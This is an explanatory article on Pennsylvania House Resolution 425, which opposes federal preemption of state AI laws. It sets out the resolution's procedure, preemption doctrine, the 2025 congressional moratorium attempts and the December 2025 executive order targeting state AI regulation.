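# Pennsylvania House Resolution 425 and the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

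## House Resolution 425 and the legal terms behind it

Pennsylvania House Resolution 425 (HR 425) is a non-binding measure from the 2025–2026 session of the Pennsylvania House of Representatives. It would ask the United States Congress to stop trying to prevent states from regulating artificial intelligence, and ask President Trump and the Justice Department to stop threatening states that do. The resolution responds to a series of federal proposals that began in 2025. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes one of them, a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, as a decade-long moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. The Senate struck that provision on 1 July 2025, but the idea came back in other forms.

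Representative James Haddock, a Democrat from Luzerne County, introduced HR 425 on 5 March 2026 with six other Democrats. It went to the Committee on Communications and Technology on 9 March, according to the Pennsylvania House of Representatives' *House Resolution No. 425* (2026). The committee's chair, Joseph Ciresi, is a co-sponsor. On 29 April the committee voted 14–12 along party lines to "report" the resolution, or release it to the full House, according to the Altoona Mirror's *House committee OKs AI campaign* (2026). The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HR 425* (2026) lists the resolution that day as "Reported as committed", the usual phrase for a measure that leaves committee unamended.

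The April vote was only in committee, so it did not make HR 425 the position of the House. *Committee advances legislation to inform the public on safe AI use*, an announcement from the majority party, the Pennsylvania House Democrats, described the measure as moving to the House floor for consideration. Even if the House adopted it, the resolution would not bind anyone in Washington or change Pennsylvania law. The only order in its text is for the House's chief clerk to send out copies.

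### A resolution of one chamber

Pennsylvania's legislative procedure manual, part of the Pennsylvania Code, reserves bills for proposing new statutes or changing existing ones. A bill has to pass both chambers and then goes to the governor. Resolutions serve other purposes, and the Code's *Single house resolutions* defines the simplest kind as one that "does not require or contemplate concurrence by the other house". Most of the common uses in the manual are procedural, such as adopting rules, fixing the last day for introducing bills, and taking a measure away from a committee.

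A concurrent resolution needs the agreement of both chambers. The manual lists "memorializing Congress", the old term for sending Congress a formal request, under *Concurrent resolutions* in the Pennsylvania Code. HR 425 makes its request through a House resolution instead. This is not improper, since the manual only describes common practice, but an adopted HR 425 would express the view of the House alone because the Pennsylvania Senate would have no vote on it. Ohio legislators with the same aim chose a concurrent resolution. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Concurrent Resolution 31*, which would urge Congress to reject any moratorium on state AI laws, needs the agreement of both Ohio chambers.

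The Pennsylvania House numbers simple and concurrent resolutions in one series, so the letters "HR" do not show which kind a measure is. HR 25 of the same session was a concurrent resolution to create a State Song Commission. LegiPlex's *Pennsylvania House Bill HR25* (2025) shows that the House adopted it 142–61 in April 2025 and the Senate tabled it in June. HR 425 is written only in the name of "the House of Representatives of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania", so it would not go to the Senate.

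The Pennsylvania House of Representatives' *House Resolution No. 1* (2025), which contains the rules for the session, sets out how a resolution proceeds. A sponsor files the resolution with the chief clerk, and the Speaker refers it to a committee. Nearly every standing committee has 26 members, 14 from the majority party and 12 from the minority, and needs at least 13 votes to report anything. In Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Topper*, the Republican leader, Jesse Topper, welcomed this arrangement as suited to a closely divided chamber. A united majority can also report a measure with no minority votes and one vote to spare.

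After the committee reports a resolution, it goes on the House calendar, where a member may call it up for a vote. The rule doesn't require anyone to do so, so a reported resolution can stay on the calendar without a vote. When one does come up, members may speak for three minutes each time the chair recognises them, and a majority of those voting is enough to adopt it. For a bill, the House must hold consideration on three different days, and final passage takes a majority of all members elected, which is 102 in a chamber of 203 seats. If only 150 members voted, 76 votes would be enough to adopt HR 425, 26 fewer than a bill needs.

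Two other measures from the session show the difference. The House referred HR 2 to committee on 10 January 2025. According to LegiPlex's *Pennsylvania House Bill HR2* (2025), the committee reported it on 28 January and the House adopted it 201–0 on 26 March, after which it needed no further action. House Bill 1925 went to the same committee as HR 425 in October 2025. According to LegiScan's *PA HB1925* (2025), it left that committee in May 2026, was amended on second consideration, went through the Appropriations Committee and passed the House 144–59 on 30 September. It still needed to pass the Senate, which referred it to one of its own committees in October.

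Under another rule, a House resolution may not encourage action on a public issue unless it has legal force or a public body would take the action. HR 425 meets that condition because it appeals to Congress. On a plain reading, a resolution asking AI companies to behave better would not meet it.

### When a copy reaches Congress

If the House adopted HR 425, the chief clerk would send copies to the White House, the presiding officers of both chambers of Congress and every member of Congress from Pennsylvania. Congress calls such a document a memorial, which the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Messages, Petitions, Communications, and Memorials to Congress* (2024) defines as a request, usually from a state legislature, that Congress act or refrain from acting. The U.S. Senate prints the full text of a state legislature's memorial in the Congressional Record, while the U.S. House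 prints only the title. Each chamber refers the memorial to a committee, but committees "rarely take any formal action" on what they receive.

A request from one chamber alone qualifies as a memorial. In 2013 the Pennsylvania House adopted House Resolution No. 456, which asked Congress to set up a special committee on the National Security Agency's surveillance programme. The Congressional Record's *Memorials* (2013) lists the resolution among the memorials that the Speaker presented. It went to the Committee on Rules.

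State legislatures once claimed more authority for such resolutions. When they still elected U.S. senators, many sent their senators "instructions" on how to vote, and some senators regarded these as binding. The practice ended after voters began to elect senators directly in 1913. A legislature can now only try to persuade Congress, with whatever political influence its members have.

### Preemption

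HR 425 opposes preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which says that federal laws "shall be the supreme Law of the Land" and requires judges in every state to apply them even where state law conflicts. In *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) divide the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied preemption, where courts infer displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose.

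An invented state law makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that Pennsylvania required every video advertisement made with generative AI to show the words "Made with AI" from beginning to end, and fined advertisers who left them out. (House Bill 95, which the committee reported on the same day as HR 425, would create a real disclosure duty for AI content in advertising. The details here are made up.)

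Congress could end this duty expressly, with a sentence forbidding states to regulate AI in advertising. The effect would depend on the wording. Federal railroad law, for instance, lets states regulate safety until there is a federal rule "covering" the same subject, and the Supreme Court read that word narrowly. Federal speed limits displaced state claims that a train had gone too fast, but federal rules on crossings did not displace claims about inadequate warning devices, because those rules did not deal with the subject fully enough. A "covering" clause in an AI statute might leave Pennsylvania's label requirement in force until a federal agency wrote a rule on labels. A clause that displaced every state law "related to" AI would be much broader.

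Congress can also displace state law without mentioning it. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. The Court has found field preemption in alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. If Congress created a licensing system for AI advertising with detailed rules on every stage of production, a court might strike down Pennsylvania's label requirement even if no federal rule contradicted it.

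Conflict preemption requires an actual conflict between federal and state law, and it has two branches. One is impossibility, where a company cannot obey both laws. For example, if a federal rule fixed all the on-screen text in drug advertisements and allowed no additions, an advertiser using AI could not obey both governments. The Court's view of impossibility is fairly generous to companies. It has found impossibility even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product.

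The other branch is obstacle preemption, which can apply even when a company is able to comply with both rules (Duke University, 2022). Suppose Congress chose invisible digital watermarks for AI advertisements because it had concluded that visible labels mislead viewers. An advertiser could include both the watermark and the visible label Pennsylvania requires, but the label would frustrate Congress's purpose, and a court could set the Pennsylvania law aside for that reason.

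Under the presumption against preemption, a rule of interpretation that favors states, courts should not read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this rule in some cases and ignored it in others. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law. Several federal appeals courts have followed that view, but one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. A federal ban on state AI laws would almost certainly be express, so Pennsylvania could not count on the presumption to limit it.

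### Moratorium, ceiling, floor and savings clause

In this dispute, a moratorium is a federal ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years. It is an unusual form of express preemption because Congress need not replace the state laws it blocks. Under a ten-year moratorium, Pennsylvania's "Made with AI" law could stay on the books, but nobody could enforce it. Unless Congress wrote its own labelling rule, no enforceable state or federal law would require advertisers to show viewers such a label. After the ten years, the state could collect fines again.

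Under ceiling preemption, states may not exceed the federal standard. Suppose that Congress required an AI label for the first three seconds of an advertisement and barred state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. Several existing statutes use nearly this wording, including the federal law on pesticide labels. Pennsylvania's requirement that the label appear from start to finish would be preempted, even though an advertiser could satisfy both laws by showing it throughout. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where slaughterhouses could have followed both California's extra rules and the federal ones. But the Court has read two statutes of this type as allowing state rules that match the federal ones. Pennsylvania could therefore probably enact the three-second rule as its own law, and perhaps let injured consumers sue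 for damages that federal law did not offer.

A floor, by contrast, leaves stricter state laws in force. Congress might adopt the same three-second rule but provide, as the federal statute on electronic fund transfers does, that a state law is not inconsistent with the federal one if it protects consumers better. Pennsylvania's longer label would survive. A state law requiring only one second would be preempted, and advertisers there would have to meet the three-second requirement. Someone who objects to a moratorium may therefore accept a national AI standard, provided that it is a floor.

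A savings clause lists the state laws that a preempting statute leaves in force. Depending on its wording, it can narrow a ban greatly or very little. Suppose the ten-year moratorium had an exception for state consumer-protection laws. If Pennsylvania had put its label duty into its existing consumer-protection statute, as House Bill 95 would do with the real one, the state would have a reasonable argument that the duty was safe. The argument would be weaker if the duty were in a separate AI labelling act. If the exception covered only laws that treat AI like any other technology, the duty would probably be preempted in either statute, because it applies only to AI advertisements. Some savings clauses protect only the laws of a "State", rather than those of a "State or political subdivision", which could leave a similar Philadelphia ordinance unprotected.

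A savings clause does not rule out implied preemption either. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.*, the federal car-safety statute provided that meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law judges develop through their decisions. The Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt injury claims against Honda, but it then held that the federal scheme preempted them by implication.

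A White House plan to preempt state AI laws that impose an "undue burden" does not fit these categories. Just Security's *Beware AI Preemption Trap* points out that the phrase has no established meaning in preemption law. It comes from a separate doctrine on interstate commerce, in which courts weigh the burden a state law places on commerce against its local benefits. It is hard to predict whether the Pennsylvania label would survive that test. Adding three words to a screen costs almost nothing, but a company with one national campaign would have to show them everywhere or make a separate version for Pennsylvania, and a judge would have to decide whether that burden was undue.

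## Congress's attempts to block state AI laws in 2025

House Republicans put the first federal proposal to block state AI laws in one subsection of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the center of President Trump's agenda, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. The rest of that section, 43201, gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the ban would protect that project from state laws that could "jeopardize our technological leadership", as Bracy reported in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. But the ban was only loosely connected to the project, since it covered almost any use of AI and the money was mainly for systems inside the Commerce Department.

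### What the ban covered

The moratorium's wording changed between the committee and the House floor. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated 11 May, would have barred any state or "political subdivision", such as a city or county, from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI for ten years after enactment. The version that the House passed, recorded in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), covered state and local laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI "entered into interstate commerce". The phrase about commerce probably narrowed the ban very little, because most commercial AI products cross state lines. But it would have helped the government defend the ban in court, since Congress usually relies on its power over interstate commerce to pass such a law.

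Both versions barred enforcement only, so legislatures could still have passed AI laws.

The ban applied to AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The drafters took their definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute. They defined an AI system to include hardware, tools and data systems that rely on AI even in part. The committee's version also listed software and applications, which were dropped before the floor vote, though "tool" and "data system" would probably cover most of the same products. An automated decision system was any computational process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This definition went well beyond what most people call AI and would include even a decades-old statistical formula that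 a bank uses for credit scoring. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* listed hiring, housing and government benefits among the areas where the ban would block new state laws.

The ban had exceptions, listed under the heading "rule of construction". States could still enforce laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to make AI easier to adopt by simplifying procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement. Beyond that, a state law could not place substantive requirements on AI, including those on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and taxes. Such a requirement was allowed only if federal law imposed it or if it came from a "generally applicable law" that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. Any fee or bond had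 to be reasonable, reflect costs and treat AI like comparable systems.

Under these rules, Pennsylvania could not have enforced the hypothetical "Made with AI" law, but it could still have enforced a law against deceiving customers in any advertisement, whatever software the advertiser used. Before the floor vote, the House added an exception for any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". If Pennsylvania had made it a crime to omit the label, prosecutors could have kept bringing charges. The exception would have given legislatures a reason to make violations of AI rules crimes, even where a civil fine would have been enough.

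An analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concluded that the ban would potentially spare civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws that treat AI like any other technology. It also described the text as "double-negative nested exceptions to exceptions". Because the word "and" joins the exceptions for AI-friendly laws, neutral requirements and cost-based fees, a judge reading the text literally could require a law to satisfy all of them at once. An ordinary consumer-protection statute would then not have been exempt, because its primary purpose is not to help AI spread. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this, since the words about generally applicable laws would have almost no effect.

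Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024. Daniel Pietragallo, a former lawyer for the state, said at an IAPP conference that Colorado would be unable to enforce that law under the ban. The state also could not have enforced consumers' right, under its privacy law, to opt out of automated decisions. But Bracy reported that Pietragallo thought the state might still sue over some of the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice, if its lawyers left the words "automated decision making" out of the case.

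### The House votes

The Energy and Commerce Committee took up its part of the bill on 13 May, in a session that lasted until the next afternoon. It spent about three hours on the communications title, which contained the ban. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the ban, according to Rep. Barragán, a California Democrat on the committee. The amendment failed 24–29, and the committee then approved the title unchanged by 29–24 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Full Committee Markup*, 2025). The vote on Pallone's amendment is the better guide to members' views on the ban, because the title also provided for radio spectrum auctions.

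The House Budget Committee voted the wider bill down on 16 May, but Republican leaders revived it, and the full House passed it 215–214 on 22 May, the IAPP reported. *Pa. officials demand Congress remove AI regulation ban* (White, 2025) reports that every Republican House member from Pennsylvania voted for the bill and every Pennsylvania Democrat against it. The bill also covered taxes, spending and much else, so these votes are weak evidence of any member's views on state AI laws. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the ban, said at a hearing on 5 June that she had changed her mind.

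Supporters mostly argued that companies could not cope with a "patchwork" of differing state rules. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said that AI "doesn't understand state borders", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Others pointed to competition with China. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI law, also supported the idea. His spokesman said that a moratorium would give Congress "a chance to figure this out" and write a national solution. But the House text would not have required Congress to write one, and the ban would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress did.

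Mehrdad Mahdavi, who helps run a machine-learning laboratory at Penn State, told White that he agreed with supporters that a ban could promote innovation by sparing developers conflicting state rules, but that it risked a "decade-long regulatory void". Mahdavi preferred floor preemption.

### Letters from Pennsylvania

Officials of both parties in Harrisburg objected to the ban. Attorney General Dave Sunday, a Republican, and 39 other state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 16 May, six days before the House vote. They called the moratorium "irresponsible" and said it would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms from AI.

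State Senators Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican, and Nick Miller, a Democrat, co-chair the Pennsylvania Senate's Communications and Technology Committee. In late May they wrote to the state's two U.S. senators and 17 U.S. representatives, asking Congress to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. They argued that state legislatures are often the first to face new risks and that the ban would delay protections for residents. They also wanted room for state policy to support an AI industry centered on Pittsburgh. They offered to help write a "balanced framework" that kept a role for each state. Pennycuick's *Sens. Pennycuick and Miller Call on Congress to Remove AI Regulation Ban* gives the full text of the letter.

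Their main example was Act 125, a 2024 Pennsylvania law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate deepfakes, which they misdated to 2023. After the House vote, White also warned that the ban would probably make Act 125 unenforceable. That fear was reasonable given the committee's text, which White quoted, but by then the House had added the exception for criminal penalties. Because Act 125 creates crimes, the ban would probably not have stopped prosecutions under it.

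The largest letter came from 260 legislators in all 50 states, 30 of them from Pennsylvania. They wrote to members of both chambers of Congress that the ban would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". Government Technology's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Sign Letter Supporting State AI Regulation* names several of the Pennsylvanians:

- Representative Jesse Topper of Bedford County, the House Republican leader, who said states "should have the authority" to regulate AI
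- Senator Jay Costa of Allegheny County, the Senate Democratic leader, who thought that a ban might hold back Pittsburgh's AI industry by leaving lawmakers unable to deal with unforeseen problems
- Representative Natalie Mihalek, an Allegheny County Republican, who said of AI that "we have to wrap some parameters around it"
- Senator Pennycuick, who was also sponsoring a bill to extend the state's forgery law to deepfakes

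Joseph Ciresi, the Democratic chair of the House committee that later approved HR 425, had not seen the letter but said he would have signed it. "The federal government is trying to take over everything," Ciresi said.

Someone could sign this letter and still favor some kind of preemption. Topper and Mihalek were both worried about having no AI law at either level, which a federal standard could address. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that coordinated the letter, saw "room for a debate" about preempting particular state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of Republican support for HR 425 than they may seem. No Republican on the House committee voted for the resolution in April 2026.

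### The Senate version and the broadband money

The ban was open to a procedural challenge in the Senate. The bill was moving through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. Under the Byrd rule, senators can have a provision removed from such a bill if it has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. A ban on enforcing state laws does not, by itself, spend or raise federal money. The National Conference of State Legislatures had already argued that the proposed ban broke the rule.

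On 5 June, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, linked the ban to federal grants. Their text added $500 million to BEAD, the federal programme for state broadband networks, and required states to pause their AI rules to qualify. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, immediately planned an amendment to remove the new language. Axios (2025) reported on 22 June that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule and so would not need 60 votes.

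The main dispute was then how much money a state would risk by refusing the ban. On 25 June Cruz released another draft, which called the ban a "temporary pause". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described an "optional" $500 million programme that would not affect technology-neutral state laws. By that description, a state could turn down the new money, keep its AI laws and lose nothing else.

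The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, read the draft differently. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), it argued that the condition could reach all of BEAD's original $42.45 billion. The draft applied the pause to money made available under "this section", and that section was the entire BEAD statute. Federal officials had committed the original money to the states but had not yet paid out most of it.

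If Pennsylvania had declined the new grants and continued to enforce its AI laws, it would still have had to certify, in the regular reports that every BEAD recipient files, that it was complying with the pause. If the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD had rejected the certification, the state could not have spent its existing grant. The agency could also have withdrawn the grant and required the pause before awarding it again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this reading more plausible by writing that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional programme could do only if every state joined.

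Cruz's next draft suggests the concern was justified. Bloomberg reported on 26 June that the parliamentarian had advised a rewrite, and the text released the next day dealt with nearly every problem the Center for American Progress had listed. The Center was still worried about one phrase, which referred to money "in addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated". Insurance Journal (2025) described the new draft as restricting access only to the $500 million fund.

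### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

The narrower financial penalty did not satisfy Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban from the start. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five. It also exempted state laws on certain subjects, including child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or image, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

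That condition may have defeated the purpose of the list. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published the same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the condition probably applied to every kind of law named, partly because a comma set it apart from the last item. On that reading, the compromise would have failed to protect the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn had in mind, because the act is aimed almost entirely at AI and nearly all of its burden would fall on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock acknowledged that other readings were possible but expected companies to sue over the question. If they were right, a state law aimed specifically at harm done with AI was less likely to survive than a broader one.

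The free-market R Street Institute, in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, treated the exemptions as real concessions by Cruz. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the exemptions would help technology companies in court. She argued in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the new wording would require states, school districts and parents suing social media companies to prove that a law did not unduly burden the companies. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had warned that so much litigation could produce another patchwork.

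Blackburn abandoned the deal late on 30 June. In a statement published in Hendrix's *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025), she said that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She would accept preemption only after Congress passed national laws on children's online safety and privacy, which could themselves override state law.

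Early on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments, the Senate approved an amendment from Blackburn, Cantwell and others to remove the ban. The vote was 99–1, according to Inside Privacy, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed. Pennsylvania's senators, the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat John Fetterman, therefore both voted for the amendment. In May, neither office had answered White's questions about the ban.

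The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz also voted to remove the language, as Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) noted. He blamed "outside interests" for the failure of the deal and urged colleagues to strike the provision. By then, the provision had probably lost its majority. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so if the Democrats stayed united, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Before the vote, Gross had named Hawley, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as likely opponents, and Blackburn brought the total to four.

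Axios (2025) reported two main objections among Republican senators. Some thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and some did not want to endanger popular internet grants. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked congressional leaders on 27 June to remove the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, listed the conservative Heritage Foundation and 40 attorneys general among the opponents.

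Later on 1 July, the Senate passed the budget bill without the ban, 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version 218–214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day. Guthrie said supporters were "still gonna work it".

### The defence bill

By 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt to block state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). This annual defence policy bill attracts unrelated proposals because Congress treats it as a bill that must pass. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, led the effort, with support from technology companies and the White House's AI chief. Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard"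 and told Congress to put it in the defence bill or pass a separate bill.

Supporters published no text. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the legislators' letter, complained in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither the House nor the Senate had included preemption in the defence bill it had already passed. Broadband Breakfast still found the proposed wording unclear in December, when it covered the end of the attempt in *Scalise* (2025). Without a text, nobody outside the negotiations could judge whether Scalise wanted another bare moratorium or a federal standard to replace state laws.

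Sunday objected again, this time with 35 other attorneys general, including those of Republican-led states such as Idaho and Tennessee and of Scalise's own state, Louisiana. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Coalition Objecting to Federal Moratorium on State Regulation* cited the office's felony charges against at least six people under Act 125 as a reason for the letter. Since the new proposal's text was not public, it is impossible to know whether it would have affected those cases. The attorneys general asked Congress to work with them on federal protections instead.

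The proposal never reached a recorded vote, so explanations for its failure rely on what members of Congress said. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, gave the clearest one. "It doesn't have enough support," he said, as The Daily Signal quoted from Politico. Democrats opposed the proposal, as did several Republican members and governors, including Florida's Ron DeSantis, who called it a "subsidy to Big Tech". Supporters had also lost the advantage of reconciliation, because a defence bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. They would have needed Democratic votes as well as a united Republican Party.

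On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but that leaders were looking at others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). A fuller version of the story in Insurance Journal (2025) described this as the technology companies' second defeat of the year. The compromise text, released on 7 December, ran to more than 3,000 pages and left preemption out, MeriTalk reported. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) reports that Trump announced the next morning that he would act by executive order that week.

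## The executive order of December 2025 and the White House framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill. The order instructs federal officials to sue states, withhold certain grants and look for existing federal powers that might override state AI laws, but it doesn't cancel any state law itself. The official text is the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

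In Section 1, the administration complains that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some state laws push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. It singles out only one law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". It also accepts in this section that it must work with Congress to create a national standard, and presents the rest of the order as a stopgap until that standard exists.

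Section 2, a single sentence, declares a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Later sections use this policy as the standard for judging state laws, but it states only a goal, with no test for whether a law conflicts with it. An official could conclude that almost any state law that costs AI companies money conflicts with the policy, or that very few do.

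### The task force and the list of "onerous" laws

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The Justice Department established it in a memo of 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. It also allows suits against laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". That phrase lets the task force choose its targets freely, but a judge would need a legal reason to strike a law down, beyond a conflict with the President's policy.

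Section 4 required the Commerce Secretary to publish an evaluation of state AI laws within 90 days, by 11 March 2026. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws to refer to the task force. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the Constitution, including the First Amendment, by forcing companies to disclose information. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), expected the evaluation to list rules on bias testing, impact assessments and transparency. LawAI, a legal research group, presumed that it would include Colorado's law.

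The disclosure category could be read narrowly or broadly. Courts usually let states require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising, so the hypothetical "Made with AI" label requirement would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The Commerce Department could still list it, because the order asks only for laws that "may" compel an unconstitutional disclosure. A listed law would remain enforceable, but other parts of the order attach consequences to being listed.

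One of those is the broadband condition in Section 5. Another is in Section 6, which requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list.

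Section 7, which does not depend on the list, gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". For example, suppose a company uses AI to score job applicants, and a state forbids discriminatory scoring. The company finds that the model gives one group lower scores and adjusts them. On the administration's theory, the original scores were truthful and the adjusted ones are false, so the state has required a deception that federal law prohibits.

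This argument has two weak steps. First, a score predicting job performance is an estimate that may be less accurate for one group than another. If it is, the adjustment could make it more truthful. Second, under the FTC's usual approach, a practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and an employer that knows how the vendor adjusted the scores is unlikely to be misled. The theory would work better against a law that required a chatbot to give users a false answer and conceal that it was false, but the order gives no example of such a law.

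Section 8 asks two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal statute preempting state AI laws that conflict with the policy. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety
- computing and data center infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI
- other topics "as shall be determined"

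The exemptions limit only what the advisers may recommend to Congress, so they are narrower than the carve-out for child safety from "federal preemption efforts" that ZwillGen described. Sections 3 to 5 do not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. Section 9 adds that officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so the order gives them no new powers.

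### Missed deadlines

Three of the tasks due on 11 March were still unfinished on 24 April 2026, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its broadband conditions, and the FTC had not issued its statement. The FCC's 90 days had not begun because there was no list. In July, the FTC released a proposed version of its statement for comment.

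Pennsylvania was therefore not on any published list in April. Axios described the overdue work as not completed or not publicly announced, so officials may have had an unpublished list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026), a later account of the federal campaign against state AI laws, does not mention a Commerce list.

Meanwhile, the White House was contacting legislators in Republican-led states about bills it disliked. Axios called this a "whack-a-mole approach" that substituted for a federal policy. Still, in June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found that states overall were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

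The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was responsible for the broadband conditions. Nine days before Trump signed the order, NTIA had said publicly that it expected to let states spend what they had saved, although it had not made a final decision. In a letter dated 16 December, the Office of Senator Luján (2025) quoted that remark and asked NTIA for a timetable and any conditions it planned to set.

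NTIA announced on 6 March that it needed more time to issue the guidance, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. The guidance was to cover how states could spend the savings and which states might be ineligible. In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee to expect it "this summer".

In a notice on 3 September, NTIA said it would use some of the roughly $21 billion left in the programme for another round of network building, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). An NTIA spokesperson said that guidance on other uses would follow once the agency had a better idea of what the new round would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Neither outlet reported a condition about AI laws in the notice.

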